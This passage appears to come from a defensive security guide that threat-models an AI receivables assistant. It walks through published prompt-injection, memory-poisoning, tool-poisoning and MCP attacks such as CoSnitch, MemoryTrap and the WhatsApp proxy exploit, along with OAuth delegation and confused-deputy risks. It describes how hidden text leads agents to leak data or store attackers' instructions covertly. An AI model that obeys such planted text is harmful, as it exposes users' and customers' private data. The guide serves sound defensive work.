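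An email that has passed a mailbox's filters can still be hostile. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* that the standard checks on email confirm only that a message is authorised for its domain. An attacker can pass them by using their own domain or a compromised account, and hostile text can also arrive in a forwarded message or through a mailing list. The interfaces agents use to read mail usually leave out the authentication details, so the model has little besides the "From" line to identify the sender.

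Mailboxes also tend to be more sensitive than their owners expect. Researchers at the security company Varonis tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant by having it fetch a recent message from a connected inbox, and the message contained a plain-text password. The receivables mailbox is meant for invoice correspondence, but people will have sent it bank details and perhaps complaints about named employees.

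Dehghantanha warns that a document search component without access control can return documents the user has no right to see. The authority arrows on the map showed that the contract library has this fault, so it can expose a contract to the wrong clerk even without an attacker. The team should therefore ask who would suffer if a dataset reached any user of the agent, as well as any outsider. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that protections of this kind don't substitute for one another. Access control on the search doesn't protect a secret that someone has pasted into the agent's standing instructions.

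A search that respects permissions can still expose files that were shared too widely. If someone once shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, the agent may find it for anyone who asks a loosely related question. Before the agent, an employee would have needed to know that the file existed. Sharing settings can also affect how far the data can be trusted. Anyone who takes over one employee's account can change a folder that every employee can edit, and a folder shared with a supplier is open to the supplier's staff.

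Summaries cause the most trouble, because they can leave no record of where their contents came from. Suppose a customer claims in a note that a debt is in dispute. The assistant includes the claim in a summary and emails the summary to the finance team from the shared address, and the mail system files a copy in the mailbox. A week later, the assistant searches the mailbox and finds the customer's claim in a message that appears to come from the company.

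The open-source personal agent OpenClaw applies the combining rule to its memory, according to its documentation. When the software merges two memory entries, it records the origins of both in the new entry, without relying on the model. The owner can then delete the entries that came from a chosen session, but paraphrases and direct edits still need a separate review.

### How little poisoned text a search needs

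A mix of data gets the trust rating of its least trusted part, so one untrusted document makes a whole collection untrusted. This applies even to a library of a million documents, because an attacker only has to corrupt the few passages that the search will return.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) picked a set of questions and chose a false answer to each. For every question, they wrote texts designed to rank highly in a search for it and lead a model to the false answer. When they added five such texts per question to a collection of millions, the model gave the false answer about 90% of the time.

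These texts worked as false evidence, so they could have misled even a model that ignored every hidden instruction. An attacker who got a forged amendment into the contract library could make the assistant quote a 90-day payment term to every clerk who asked, until someone removed the forgery.

### How memory turns one input into a lasting source

Some agents keep notes between sessions, such as the user's preferences, facts about their work and records of past tasks. An instruction in an email can influence the agent only while the email is in the context window, unless the agent copies the instruction into its notes. The instruction can then affect later sessions that have nothing to do with the email.

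Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which text gets into memory:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember something.
- Its standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems important, and the model decides what that is.
- The software condenses a long conversation and stores the result.
- The agent turns a task it has just completed into a reusable procedure.

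Only the first of these requires anything that looks like a command. An attacker can exploit the second with a plausible false fact and the third by repeating a claim until it looks important. The fourth may be the most harmful, because the agent will follow a stored procedure step by step, and some agents treat every run without an error as confirmation that the procedure works. The attacks Dash and colleagues tried on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, had an average success rate of 50.46%. Agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit.

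An agent can recognise an attack and still store part of it. When the security company IronCore Labs sent OpenClaw emails asking it to forward private messages, the agent recognised many of the attacks but still copied parts of them into its daily memory files, sometimes word for word. In a test that only checked for forwarded messages, the defence would have passed in these cases.

### Three cases from 2026

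Three attacks on memory published in 2026 ended in the same way but reached memory by different routes:

```
CoSnitch      web page --> summary request --> context window --> memory --> later sessions
MemoryTrap    code repository --> install script --> memory files --> later sessions
July email    stranger's email --> inbox check --> context window --> memory --> later sessions
```

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in Microsoft Copilot Personal. To exploit one of them, an attacker hides text in a web page. When a user asks Copilot to summarise the page, the hidden text enters the context window with the rest and causes Copilot to save an instruction in the user's permanent memory. The user gets a normal-looking summary. The instruction stays until the user finds it in the memory settings and deletes it, even if they change their password or end all sessions. Varonis reported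 the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them in August 2026. Microsoft rated them 8.8 out of 10 for severity, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. Varonis found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

Another of the flaws affects the user's own request, a source that most maps treat as safe. An outsider could write a link that opened Copilot with a request already filled in and ran it at once, with the user's access to connected mail and files. A team should therefore check whether its agent accepts requests from links before labelling the user's messages as trusted.

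Researchers at Cisco discovered MemoryTrap, an attack on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A user asks the agent to set up a project copied from a public repository and agrees when it offers to install the packages the project needs. One package runs a script during installation, as packages often do. The script rewrites the agent's memory files for every project on the machine, along with a settings file that adds text to every later request. In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into its system prompt, the standing instructions the model gives the most weight. The poisoned agent then recommended storing a secret key directly in the project's source code.

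An ordinary program, not the model, wrote the memory files, using the permissions of the user who started it. A team that listed only the agent's memory tool as a writer would have missed this route. The team would have found it by asking which programs can change the files. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, which gives a poisoned memory less authority. It did not regard the write itself as a fault. Cisco reports that Anthropic fully trusts the machine's user, including any script they run, and says users must vet what they install. That is a reasonable boundary for a vendor, but it leaves the memory files untrusted for any team whose developers install public packages.

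The third case comes from The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026), which describes four pieces of research from July. The other three concerned a browser extension that could forge a user's clicks, an open model that testers had corrupted with ten training examples, and connectors whose tools changed without much notice. In the memory attack, researchers connected a Gmail inbox to an agent and emailed it from an account they controlled. The emails passed the spam filter. More than half the time, the agent saved the researchers' instructions to its long-term memory without warning the user.

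### Measuring attacks on memory

That description closely matches the work of Zhang and colleagues, so the two probably shouldn't count as separate evidence. Their published experiment used a local mail server and 56 test cases. In each case, the agent found one hostile email, meant to plant a false memory, among ordinary ones. The attacker could send nothing else and saw no response. In a later session, the researchers asked a question to which the false memory was relevant. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the memory, did not reveal this to the user, and later acted on it.

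| Agent and model | Scheduled inbox check | User asks for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

Scheduled checks were more dangerous, at least partly because the agent often sends the user nothing after one, so the user has nothing to notice. Five cruder attacks, which used handwritten templates, never fully succeeded against either model, so anyone who tested only with those would have concluded that the agents were safe. A detector for incoming mail missed about 92% of the hostile messages.

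The researchers also tried having the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. The attack's full success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and from 48.2% to 23.2% for the agent with Sonnet 4.6. However, the first agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the second in 33.9%. Asking for a report mostly made the attack visible, and the user would still have had to read the report and delete the entry.

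Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a similar attack on five agents with four models. About 98% of their hostile texts reached memory, and about 60% later took effect. The 98% figure is probably due more to the agents than to the attack. Torres and colleagues note that agents with long-term memory tend to record every interaction, and such an agent will store a hostile email as readily as any other.

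Their main example could easily happen in a finance department. An attacker writes that a colleague's email address has changed, the agent remembers the new address, and the next message for that colleague goes to the attacker. The email contains no suspicious command, and people do change their addresses. This is one reason to label memory by its sources instead of relying on a filter to recognise bad entries. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on memory, similarly reports that defences applied when an entry is written to memory work much less well once an attack goes beyond direct corruption.

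All these experiments started with hostile text that had already reached the agent, and stronger models have appeared since, so the percentages are poor estimates of how often an attack would succeed today. They are better evidence that memory can carry an outsider's text from one session to another, which is enough to justify an arrow on the map.

### When several people share a memory

If several users share an agent's memory, the combining rule applies across all their sessions, so the memory is as untrusted as the least trustworthy content any session has read and as sensitive as the most private data any session has stored. One clerk who opens a hostile email could expose every other clerk to it. One user's confidential data can also turn up in another's answers.

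There is less evidence for poisoned memory spreading between users than for the single-user attacks. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) presents MemoryTrap as an example. Cisco's own account shows the attack persisting across projects, sessions and restarts on one user's machine, and mentions colleagues only as people who might pick up the agent's bad advice. Zhang and colleagues tested only single users, and Dash and colleagues left shared memory out of their study. The risk follows from the design, but neither experiment measured how quickly a poisoned entry would spread.

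### Labels for the receivables assistant

The team can now label the four datasets on its map:

| Dataset | Who can put text into it | Who would suffer if it got out | Untrusted | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Customers, in the notes field | Customers | Yes | Yes |
| Shared mailbox | Anyone who sends an email | Customers, staff and the company | Yes | Yes |
| Contract library | The company's lawyers | The company and its customers | No | Yes |
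| Web pages | Anyone with a website | Nobody | Yes | No |

Three datasets are untrusted and three are sensitive. Customer records and the mailbox are in both groups, so a single search of either can give the assistant both an attacker's instructions and sensitive data.

The contract library is rated "No" on the assumption that the lawyers write every contract from the company's own template. The team can test this by checking where the last twenty files came from. If even one is a customer's own draft, the library is untrusted too. The clerk's request counts as trusted only while the chat window blocks requests that arrive through links. Tool descriptions also enter the context window, and whether they can be trusted depends on who runs each server.

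The assistant has no memory, so there is no fifth row. If the platform's vendor adds memory, it will be empty and harmless at first, but it will become both untrusted and sensitive once a session saves something from a customer's email. After that, even a session that opens only the contract library could begin with text from a customer's email in its context window.

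## Rating tools and MCP servers

The data labels show where an attacker could get text into the receivables assistant and what would be worth stealing. The assistant's tools determine what the attacker could do next. A tool's name is a poor guide to what the tool can do ("fetch web page" sounds as if it only reads), so the team fills in a rating sheet for each tool.

### Six questions about each tool

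1. What does it read?
2. What does it change?
3. Can someone undo the change?
4. What does it send out, and to whom?
5. Which arguments does the model choose?
6. Who runs the code?

The answer on reading shows where a disclosure path could start, the answer on sending shows where one could end, and the answer on changes shows where a tampering path could end. Automated scanners use similar labels. Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) mentions a tool's level of trust, the sensitivity of its data and whether it could leak data, but those three labels would not identify a tool that only damages the ledger.

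Undoing a change is often harder than it looks. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an offer that a company sends to a supplier and later withdraws. The withdrawal doesn't reverse anything the supplier did in the meantime. The paper also describes an agent that pays an invoice, receives no confirmation and pays it again. The receivables assistant could record one payment twice in the same way, so the sheet should include whether repeating a call does harm.

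Arguments are the values passed to a tool when it is called, such as an email's recipient and text. If the model chooses them, anyone who misleads the model can choose them too. An email tool that always sends to the finance team is much less useful to an attacker than one that accepts any address.

A confirmation setting is also an argument, so the model can supply it without a person's approval. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid an instruction in a harmless tool's output to delete a note called "tax records 2025". One version of the deletion tool would run only if the call included `confirm=true`. Even when the hidden text didn't mention this setting, 127 of 169 attempted deletions succeeded because the model supplied it. The five models tested were low-cost ones, and one never attempted the deletion.

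### Tools with more than one role

A web-fetch tool is both a source and an outbound channel. It brings a third party's text into the context window, and it requests that text by sending a web address to the third party's server. A misled model can put data in that address, as in EchoLeak. If the model adds a customer's balance, the site's owner can read the balance in the server's log, whatever the page returns.

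Willison describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page presented as an integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. The instructions led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by visiting a malicious site.

An email tool can be risky even if it only sends replies, because the person it replies to may be an attacker. Microsoft describes a finance agent that starts work whenever an invoice mailbox receives a message, then emails the sender a confirmation. An attacker could send a message with hidden instructions to search the agent's documents and receive the results in the reply.

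General tools, such as a command line (shell) or a raw database query, are the hardest to describe because their main argument is itself a program. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) shows how a tool called `execute-command` could fetch an attacker's page, read a file of secret keys and upload the keys. The current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), includes an example tool, `execute_sql`, whose two arguments are a region and the entire query.

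The team should rate a tool by everything it can reach. Even if the builder only uses a database tool to look up sales figures, the sheet has to list every table that the tool's account can read or change. For a shell, the sheet has to list the files, programs and network connections available on the machine it runs on.

Microsoft goes further and treats an agent's capabilities as equivalent to running code in a sandbox made up of everything the agent can do. This is useful for considering the worst case for a whole agent, but it is too coarse for individual tools, since a tool that looks up one invoice by its number is much safer than a shell. However, faulty code can turn a narrow tool into a general one. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws across 11 agent frameworks that let attackers run their own code.

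### What an MCP server adds to the map

Connecting an MCP server adds another party to the map as well as more tools. The server's tool descriptions enter the context window before the agent calls anything, so a hostile description can manipulate the agent even if it never uses the tool. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* calls this "line jumping". The more common name, "tool poisoning", comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025).

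The server also receives the arguments of every call to its tools. Willison shows a tool that adds two numbers but has a third argument, "sidenote". The tool's description instructs the model to read a private file and put the contents in the sidenote. The tool returns the correct sum and sends the file to an outside address. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a version that instructs the model to forward the whole conversation when a common phrase, such as "thank you", appears.

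The answer to "Who runs the code?" may need to name both whoever operates the server and whoever wrote it. A company can install a stranger's server on its own machine, where the stranger doesn't automatically see the tool-call arguments. But the stranger's code usually runs with the user's access to files and the network, so it could send the arguments elsewhere.

### One server misdirects another's tool

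Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack on an agent connected to two servers. One was legitimate and could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a single tool, which returned a fact of the day.

```
 first launch    attacker's server --> harmless description --> user approves tool
 second launch   attacker's server --> altered description ---> CONTEXT WINDOW
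 user's request  WhatsApp server ----> list of chats ---------> CONTEXT WINDOW
                 CONTEXT WINDOW --> model --> WhatsApp send tool --> attacker's phone
```

The altered description claimed that WhatsApp messages now had to go through a proxy. It instructed the model to use the attacker's phone number as the recipient and attach the latest list of chats, supposedly so that the proxy could check the user's identity. The next time the user sent a message, the agent sent it to the attacker with the chat history attached, without ever calling the fact-of-the-day tool.

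The application asked the user to approve the message, but the approval window showed only an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi". The stolen chats came after a long row of spaces, so the user had to scroll right to see them.

Reviewing the WhatsApp server would not have revealed the problem, and running the attacker's server in a sandbox would not have stopped it, because that server only had to supply text. On the map, the attack runs from the attacker's tool description into the context window, and from there to the WhatsApp server's send tool. The team should split the map's single arrow for tool descriptions into one arrow per server, each labelled with the name of whoever can edit that server's descriptions.

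In a second experiment, Invariant Labs put similar instructions in an ordinary WhatsApp message instead of using a hostile server. This was slightly harder, and the instructions needed rewording, but the agent still leaked the user's contacts. Removing untrusted servers therefore does not prevent attacks through incoming messages.

### Definitions that change after approval

The WhatsApp attack worked partly because the user had approved a different description. The Model Context Protocol specification still allows a server's list of tools to change. A server that supports change notices "should" send one, but only to applications that have subscribed. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, reported in March that applications did not alert users when a definition changed.

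Legitimate changes are common, which makes hostile ones harder to notice. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the latest versions of the servers it studied had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) used the version history of the official public MCP registry, collected in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised. In 40.6%, the names and identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed.

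Much of that 40.6% is probably harmless rewriting, since 36.4% of the servers had changed their description text. The 370 servers whose connection address changed to a different host are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, but an application can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so a swap like the one in the WhatsApp attack would leave no trace there.

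One defence is to store a copy of every definition at approval and block the tool if the definition changes. Trail of Bits offers a free program that does this and prompts a person to approve each update. This would have caught the altered description, but it can't detect new code behind an unchanged definition. *ProbeID* (2026) tests a tool's behaviour instead, by repeating earlier calls and comparing the results. In an experiment with 16 tasks, this cut the share of calls corrupted after a hostile change from 6.3% to 1.7%. But it caught only three of seven real changes, mostly because it had too few earlier calls to compare.

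*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that rechecking only the servers that have changed before misses too many changes. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text and also rechecking all servers regularly.

### Why hints prove little

The protocol lets a server attach four hints to each tool. An application can use them to decide, for example, whether to ask the user before calling the tool.

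| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite, not just add | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | True |

The hints default to the riskiest values. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to them in the July revision. Applications must treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol project explains on its blog (2026) that a server can mark a tool as read-only "and delete your files anyway".

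Whoever writes a tool also writes its hints, so an attacker would choose hints that avoid an approval prompt. A team can safely believe a hint that makes a tool look more dangerous, since an attacker gains little from it, but should ignore reassuring hints from an untrusted server. If the company runs the server, the hints are useful documentation to check against the code.

Even accurate hints cover only a small part of the rating sheet. An email tool and a web-fetch tool would both count as open-world, although the first mainly sends data out and the second also brings in text from strangers. No hint covers the sensitivity of the data or the arguments the model chooses. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on servers in the official registry and found that many supply hints, but that these can't fully express whether an action is reversible.

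Most applications ignore the hints. Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 open-source applications and development kits that connect to MCP servers. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive did not affect whether the software asked for approval, and 32 had no approval step by default.

### Measurements of public servers

Zhao and colleagues called attacks like the GitHub case, in which planted text makes an agent combine several legitimate tools, "parasitic toolchain" attacks. To find out how common the tools used in such attacks are, they collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two hosting platforms and a public list. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, and three reviewers checked the results. The researchers then ran the risky-looking tools in a real application.

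The study confirmed that 1,062 tools, or 8.7%, could read outsiders' text, access private data or send data out. This is probably an undercount, since about 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain and others wouldn't run reliably. At least one such tool appeared on 27.2% of servers, but this doesn't make those servers faulty. A mail server, for example, is supposed to send mail. Only two servers offered all three abilities, so an attacker would usually need tools from several servers, and users do connect several.

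The researchers also built ten chains from popular tools and tried each ten times with approval prompts turned off. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a record-collection manager, which have little in common. In a separate test of one chain, every attempt failed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while most succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four models are now old, so the survey of tools is more useful than these success rates.

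Ordinary security mistakes seem to be more common than hostile tool descriptions. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers in the official registry and, after correcting for false alarms, estimated that 7.6% had a serious weakness. Most of the affected servers accepted network connections without proper authentication. The scan found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, but it could only recognise obvious ones. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 running servers that were reachable over the internet, and 68 of the vulnerabilities it found received official advisories.

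Yao and colleagues estimated that 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step on the server. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry, including the 200 most popular, and counted a tool as destructive if it could permanently delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

### Agent skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that the agent takes the text as instructions and runs the scripts as programs. A skill therefore needs a rating sheet too, but its listing won't contain all the information needed to complete one. The study examined 6,309 listings and found that most of what skills could do was not declared in a form users could inspect before installation.

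Estimates of how many skills are dangerous vary enormously, mainly because they count different things:

- Scanners on three marketplaces flagged between 6.0% and 46.8% of skills, according to Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*.
- *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found high-severity problems in 5.2% of 31,132 skills.
- *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) processed 98,380 skills and confirmed 157, or 0.16%, as malicious.

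Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that scanners had flagged, compared each skill with the software project around it, and found that only 15 cases still looked suspicious. This suggests that most alarms are false, although a skill can match its project and still give an agent too much power. The malicious share also depends on timing, since *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 703 malicious skills collected from public repositories came mostly from a few large campaigns.

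Skills can also change hands after approval. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that an attacker could have taken over. Marketplaces still linked to these repositories for 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

### How far a public registry resembles a company's servers

A public registry mostly lists young, obscure projects. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a "like", and the registry was less than a year old. Companies are more likely to run servers from their own developers and major software vendors, and an internal server may not appear in any registry. Zhao and colleagues had trouble testing servers that required business accounts, which are probably the ones companies use most.

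A tool's risk also depends on the application that runs it. When Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with 25 open-source applications, 60.7% of the pairs ran without requiring approval. Including seven commercial applications lowered the share to 47.5%.

A company therefore shouldn't use 8.7% or 7.6% as the probability that one of its own tools is risky. The surveys are more useful for deciding what to check, such as missing authentication or approval steps and changed definitions. Popular servers need checking too, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of security findings.

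### The sheet for the receivables assistant

The team can now rate the assistant's three most powerful tools:

| Question | Send email | Fetch web page | Update ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it read? | Nothing | Any public web page | The entry it is changing |
| What does it change? | The recipient's inbox and the shared mailbox, which keeps a copy | Usually nothing, though some links confirm or cancel something | Payments, due dates and debts |
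| Can someone undo it? | No | No, once the request has gone | Usually, but not what people did in the meantime |
| What does it send out? | A message, to any recipient | The web address, to the site's owner | Nothing |
| What does the model choose? | Recipient, subject and text | The whole address | Customer, invoice, type of change, amount and date |
| Who runs the code? | The agent platform's vendor | The agent platform's vendor | The company |

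Both kinds of path can end at the email tool, which can send customer data to a stranger or send customers false bank details from the company's real address.

The ledger tool sends nothing out and runs on the company's own server, but it combines three operations of very different importance. Its rating has to reflect the most harmful one, writing off a debt, even when a clerk only wants to record a payment. Splitting the tool into three would let the company rate each operation separately and give the assistant only the ones it needs.

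## Working out whose authority the agent uses

The harm a tool can do also depends on the permissions behind each call. The authority arrows on the receivables assistant's map show which identity each tool uses. For the contract library, for example, it is the builder's. The team now has to work out what each identity is allowed to do, and whether anyone could tell afterwards who had asked for what.

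### Impersonation and delegation

Many business systems check permissions with access tokens, which are pieces of data, usually signed, that software attaches to a request to show what the request may do. An authorisation server issues the token and the receiving system checks it. OAuth 2.0 is a popular standard for this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) extends it so that software can exchange one token for another, and distinguishes two ways of acting for someone else.

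Impersonation means acting with another party's identity so that the receiving system cannot tell the two apart. If the assistant impersonates a clerk, the contract library treats the request as the clerk's own. The authorisation server can still limit the token it issues to certain rights, a short period or a single use.

Delegation means acting for another party while remaining identifiable as oneself. A delegated token for the assistant might contain these lines:

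```
"sub": "clerk@company.example"
"aud": "contract-library"
"act": { "sub": "receivables-assistant" }
```

The subject (`sub`) is the person whose rights the token carries, the audience (`aud`) is the system it is meant for, and the actor (`act`) is the party using it. Without `act`, the library could identify only the clerk, not the party using the token.

To get a delegated token, the assistant's software sends the authorisation server two tokens, one for the clerk and one for itself. If it sends only the clerk's, the token it gets back can only be for impersonation. The clerk's token can also include a `may_act` field that lists who may act for the clerk, so the server can reject any other agent.

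### Four arrangements

In practice, an agent's tool calls use one of four kinds of authority:

| Arrangement | What the contract library can check | What its log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The user's token | The clerk's permissions | The clerk |
| A delegated token | The permissions of both the clerk and the assistant | The clerk and the assistant |
| A service account | The account's permissions | The account, whichever clerk asked |
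| The builder's stored credentials | The builder's permissions | The builder, even if the builder was on holiday |

When the assistant uses the clerk's token, it impersonates the clerk. It can't open anything the clerk couldn't, but after an incident, investigators may be unable to tell the clerk's actions from the assistant's. Some tokens also identify the application that requested them, which helps if the library records that identifier.

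A delegated token solves the logging problem and allows finer rules. The library could let the clerk download a contract but let the assistant only read it.

An assistant using a service account acts on its own behalf, which Jones and colleagues count as neither impersonation nor delegation. The assistant's software can add the clerk's name to each request as ordinary text, but then the library has to trust the software to fill it in correctly.

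When the assistant uses its builder's stored credentials, the library attributes its requests to the builder. This resembles impersonation, except that the builder took no part in the conversation. If the assistant leaks a contract, the log will identify the builder.

### The reach of each arrangement

Suppose a clerk may read the 40 contracts of the customers she looks after. The company lets the assistant read at most the 500 contracts of customers with overdue invoices. Thirty of the clerk's 40 customers have overdue invoices, so 30 contracts are in both groups. The builder, who maintains the library, may read 5,000 contracts.

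```
delegation, limited by both parties' rights    40 and 500 overlap in     30
the clerk's own token                                                    40
a service account with the assistant's ceiling                          500
the builder's stored credentials                                      5,000
```

The ten extra contracts reachable with the clerk's own token belong to customers who owe nothing, so the assistant has no reason to open them. The service account adds 470 contracts that the clerk isn't allowed to read. The builder's credentials add at least 4,960.

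A customer who plants an instruction in the notes field can reach whatever the assistant can reach when a clerk opens the record. Moving from the builder's credentials to limited delegation would therefore cut the number of contracts exposed to this attack from 5,000 to 30, but the attack would still work on those 30.

RFC 8693 lets the library consider both parties but leaves the rules for combining their rights to local policy, so a delegated token doesn't automatically produce the figure of 30. A library that records both names but checks only the clerk's permissions has a better log but still exposes 40 contracts. The team therefore has to find out both what the token contains and how the library decides on access.

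### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper about an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. To let the compiler record usage statistics, the company had given it permission to write to any file in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

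Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler couldn't refuse to write output to other directories, because users had good reasons to put it there. Refusing to write to the billing file wouldn't have been enough, because other files were sensitive too. The code that wrote the output had been correct until someone gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. The compiler then had authority from both the user and the company, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file.

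The receivables assistant is in the same position, with authority from the clerk, the builder and a service account. If the clerk asks about a contract that isn't one of her 40, the assistant opens it with the builder's credentials, just as the compiler opened the billing file.

An agent is also easier to confuse than a compiler. The compiler's user had to supply the file name where the compiler expected it, but a customer's note can influence the assistant from anywhere in the context window. The customer has given the assistant no authority but can still direct how it uses the authority others gave it.

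Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. This soon proved inadequate because some programs needed more than two. The fix would be worse for an agent if the model made the choice, because text that misleads the model about the task could also mislead it about which authority to use. The software around the model therefore has to choose.

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and could pass one for the billing file only if they already had access to it. For the assistant, the clerk could select a contract in the library, and the library would issue a token for that contract alone. A planted note could still name other contracts, but the assistant could not open them. However, the assistant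 could no longer search the library itself.

### Why an MCP server must not pass a token on

The assistant reaches the contract library through an MCP server. The July 2026 version of the protocol forbids that server from forwarding the token it receives. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must check that each token was meant for it and reject any that was not. When it calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorisation server.

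Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban:

- A caller whose token works directly at the next service can go around the server's own controls, such as limits on the number of requests.
- The next service's log may show the request as coming from someone other than the server that forwarded it.
- If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others.
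- A thief with a stolen token can use a server that doesn't check tokens as a relay for taking data out.

Token exchange is one way to follow the rule. The MCP server sends the authorisation server the token it received and gets back a new one whose audience is the contract library. In an example by Jones and colleagues, the new token is valid for only 60 seconds.

However, the ban doesn't specify whose permissions the new token should carry. A server that calls the library with the builder's stored credentials complies because it doesn't forward anyone's token, but it still exposes all 5,000 contracts. A vendor's assurance that its server doesn't pass tokens through therefore doesn't establish whose permissions the server uses.

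MCP servers can also become confused deputies while a user is signing in. Some servers connect all their users' applications to an outside service under one fixed identifier. Once a user has approved that identifier, the outside service may leave a cookie in the user's browser and skip the approval page next time. An attacker can register an application with the server and send the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the approval page, and the attacker receives a code that gives access as that user. The server can prevent this by asking for the user's consent separately for each application. The protocol now discourages the automatic registration that this attack needs, but servers that still support it remain exposed.

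### Builders' credentials in practice

Builders often leave their own credentials in an agent because it makes testing easy. Microsoft lists ten common misconfigurations of agents built with Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents with little or no code, and several of them concern authority. When an agent uses its builder's sign-in, every user inherits the builder's permissions. The same can happen with a single MCP tool inside an agent that otherwise uses each user's sign-in, so the team has to check every tool separately.

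Other items on the list make this worse. An agent shared with the whole company extends the builder's access to everyone who works there, and an agent that requires no sign-in extends it to anyone with the link. An orphaned agent, whose owner has left, may keep running with old connections that nobody reviews. If the builder has pasted a password or key into the agent's settings, anyone who can read those settings can use it without the agent.

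Microsoft describes a help desk agent that combines several of these mistakes. A member of the support team connects it to an internal database through an MCP tool and turns off authentication because they expect only colleagues to use it. By Microsoft's count, this simple agent has more than half of the ten problems.

Copilot Studio uses each user's own credentials by default and warns builders who change this. But Microsoft also says that certain tools use the builder's credentials by default, so an agent may be unsafe even if nobody changed its settings. Microsoft provides ready-made queries that find published agents and MCP tools using builders' credentials.

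The same agent can also use different identities in different places. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), an agent that a company shares through ChatGPT can use the connections of whoever is running it, if the connected app supports this. In Slack, the agent generally uses shared connections or ones its builder set up, because Slack can't pause a run while each user signs in. A colleague who is refused a file in ChatGPT might therefore get it by asking in Slack. The parts list needs a separate row for each place where people can start the agent, and another for scheduled runs, which have no user present.

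OpenAI's logs record each call to a connected app and how the agent obtained its authorisation. Administrators can restrict who can publish agents with shared connections. Both help a team find out which identity the agent used, but the owner of the connected app may see only that app's log.

### How authority passes down a chain of agents

Agents increasingly call other agents. Suppose the receivables assistant asks a credit agent to assess a customer, and the credit agent opens the contract. A token for this request can record the whole chain:

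```
"sub": "clerk@company.example"
"aud": "contract-library"
"act": { "sub": "credit-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "receivables-assistant" } }
```

The outer `act` is the agent making the request now, and the inner one is the agent that called it. RFC 8693 requires the library to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, because earlier actors are listed just for information.

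This rule keeps decisions simple, but it can widen access. Suppose the credit agent's own ceiling includes 36 of the clerk's 40 contracts, and 28 of those are also within the assistant's ceiling. The library checks only the clerk's and the credit agent's permissions, so it allows access to all 36. The assistant can then get information through the credit agent from eight contracts that it couldn't open directly.

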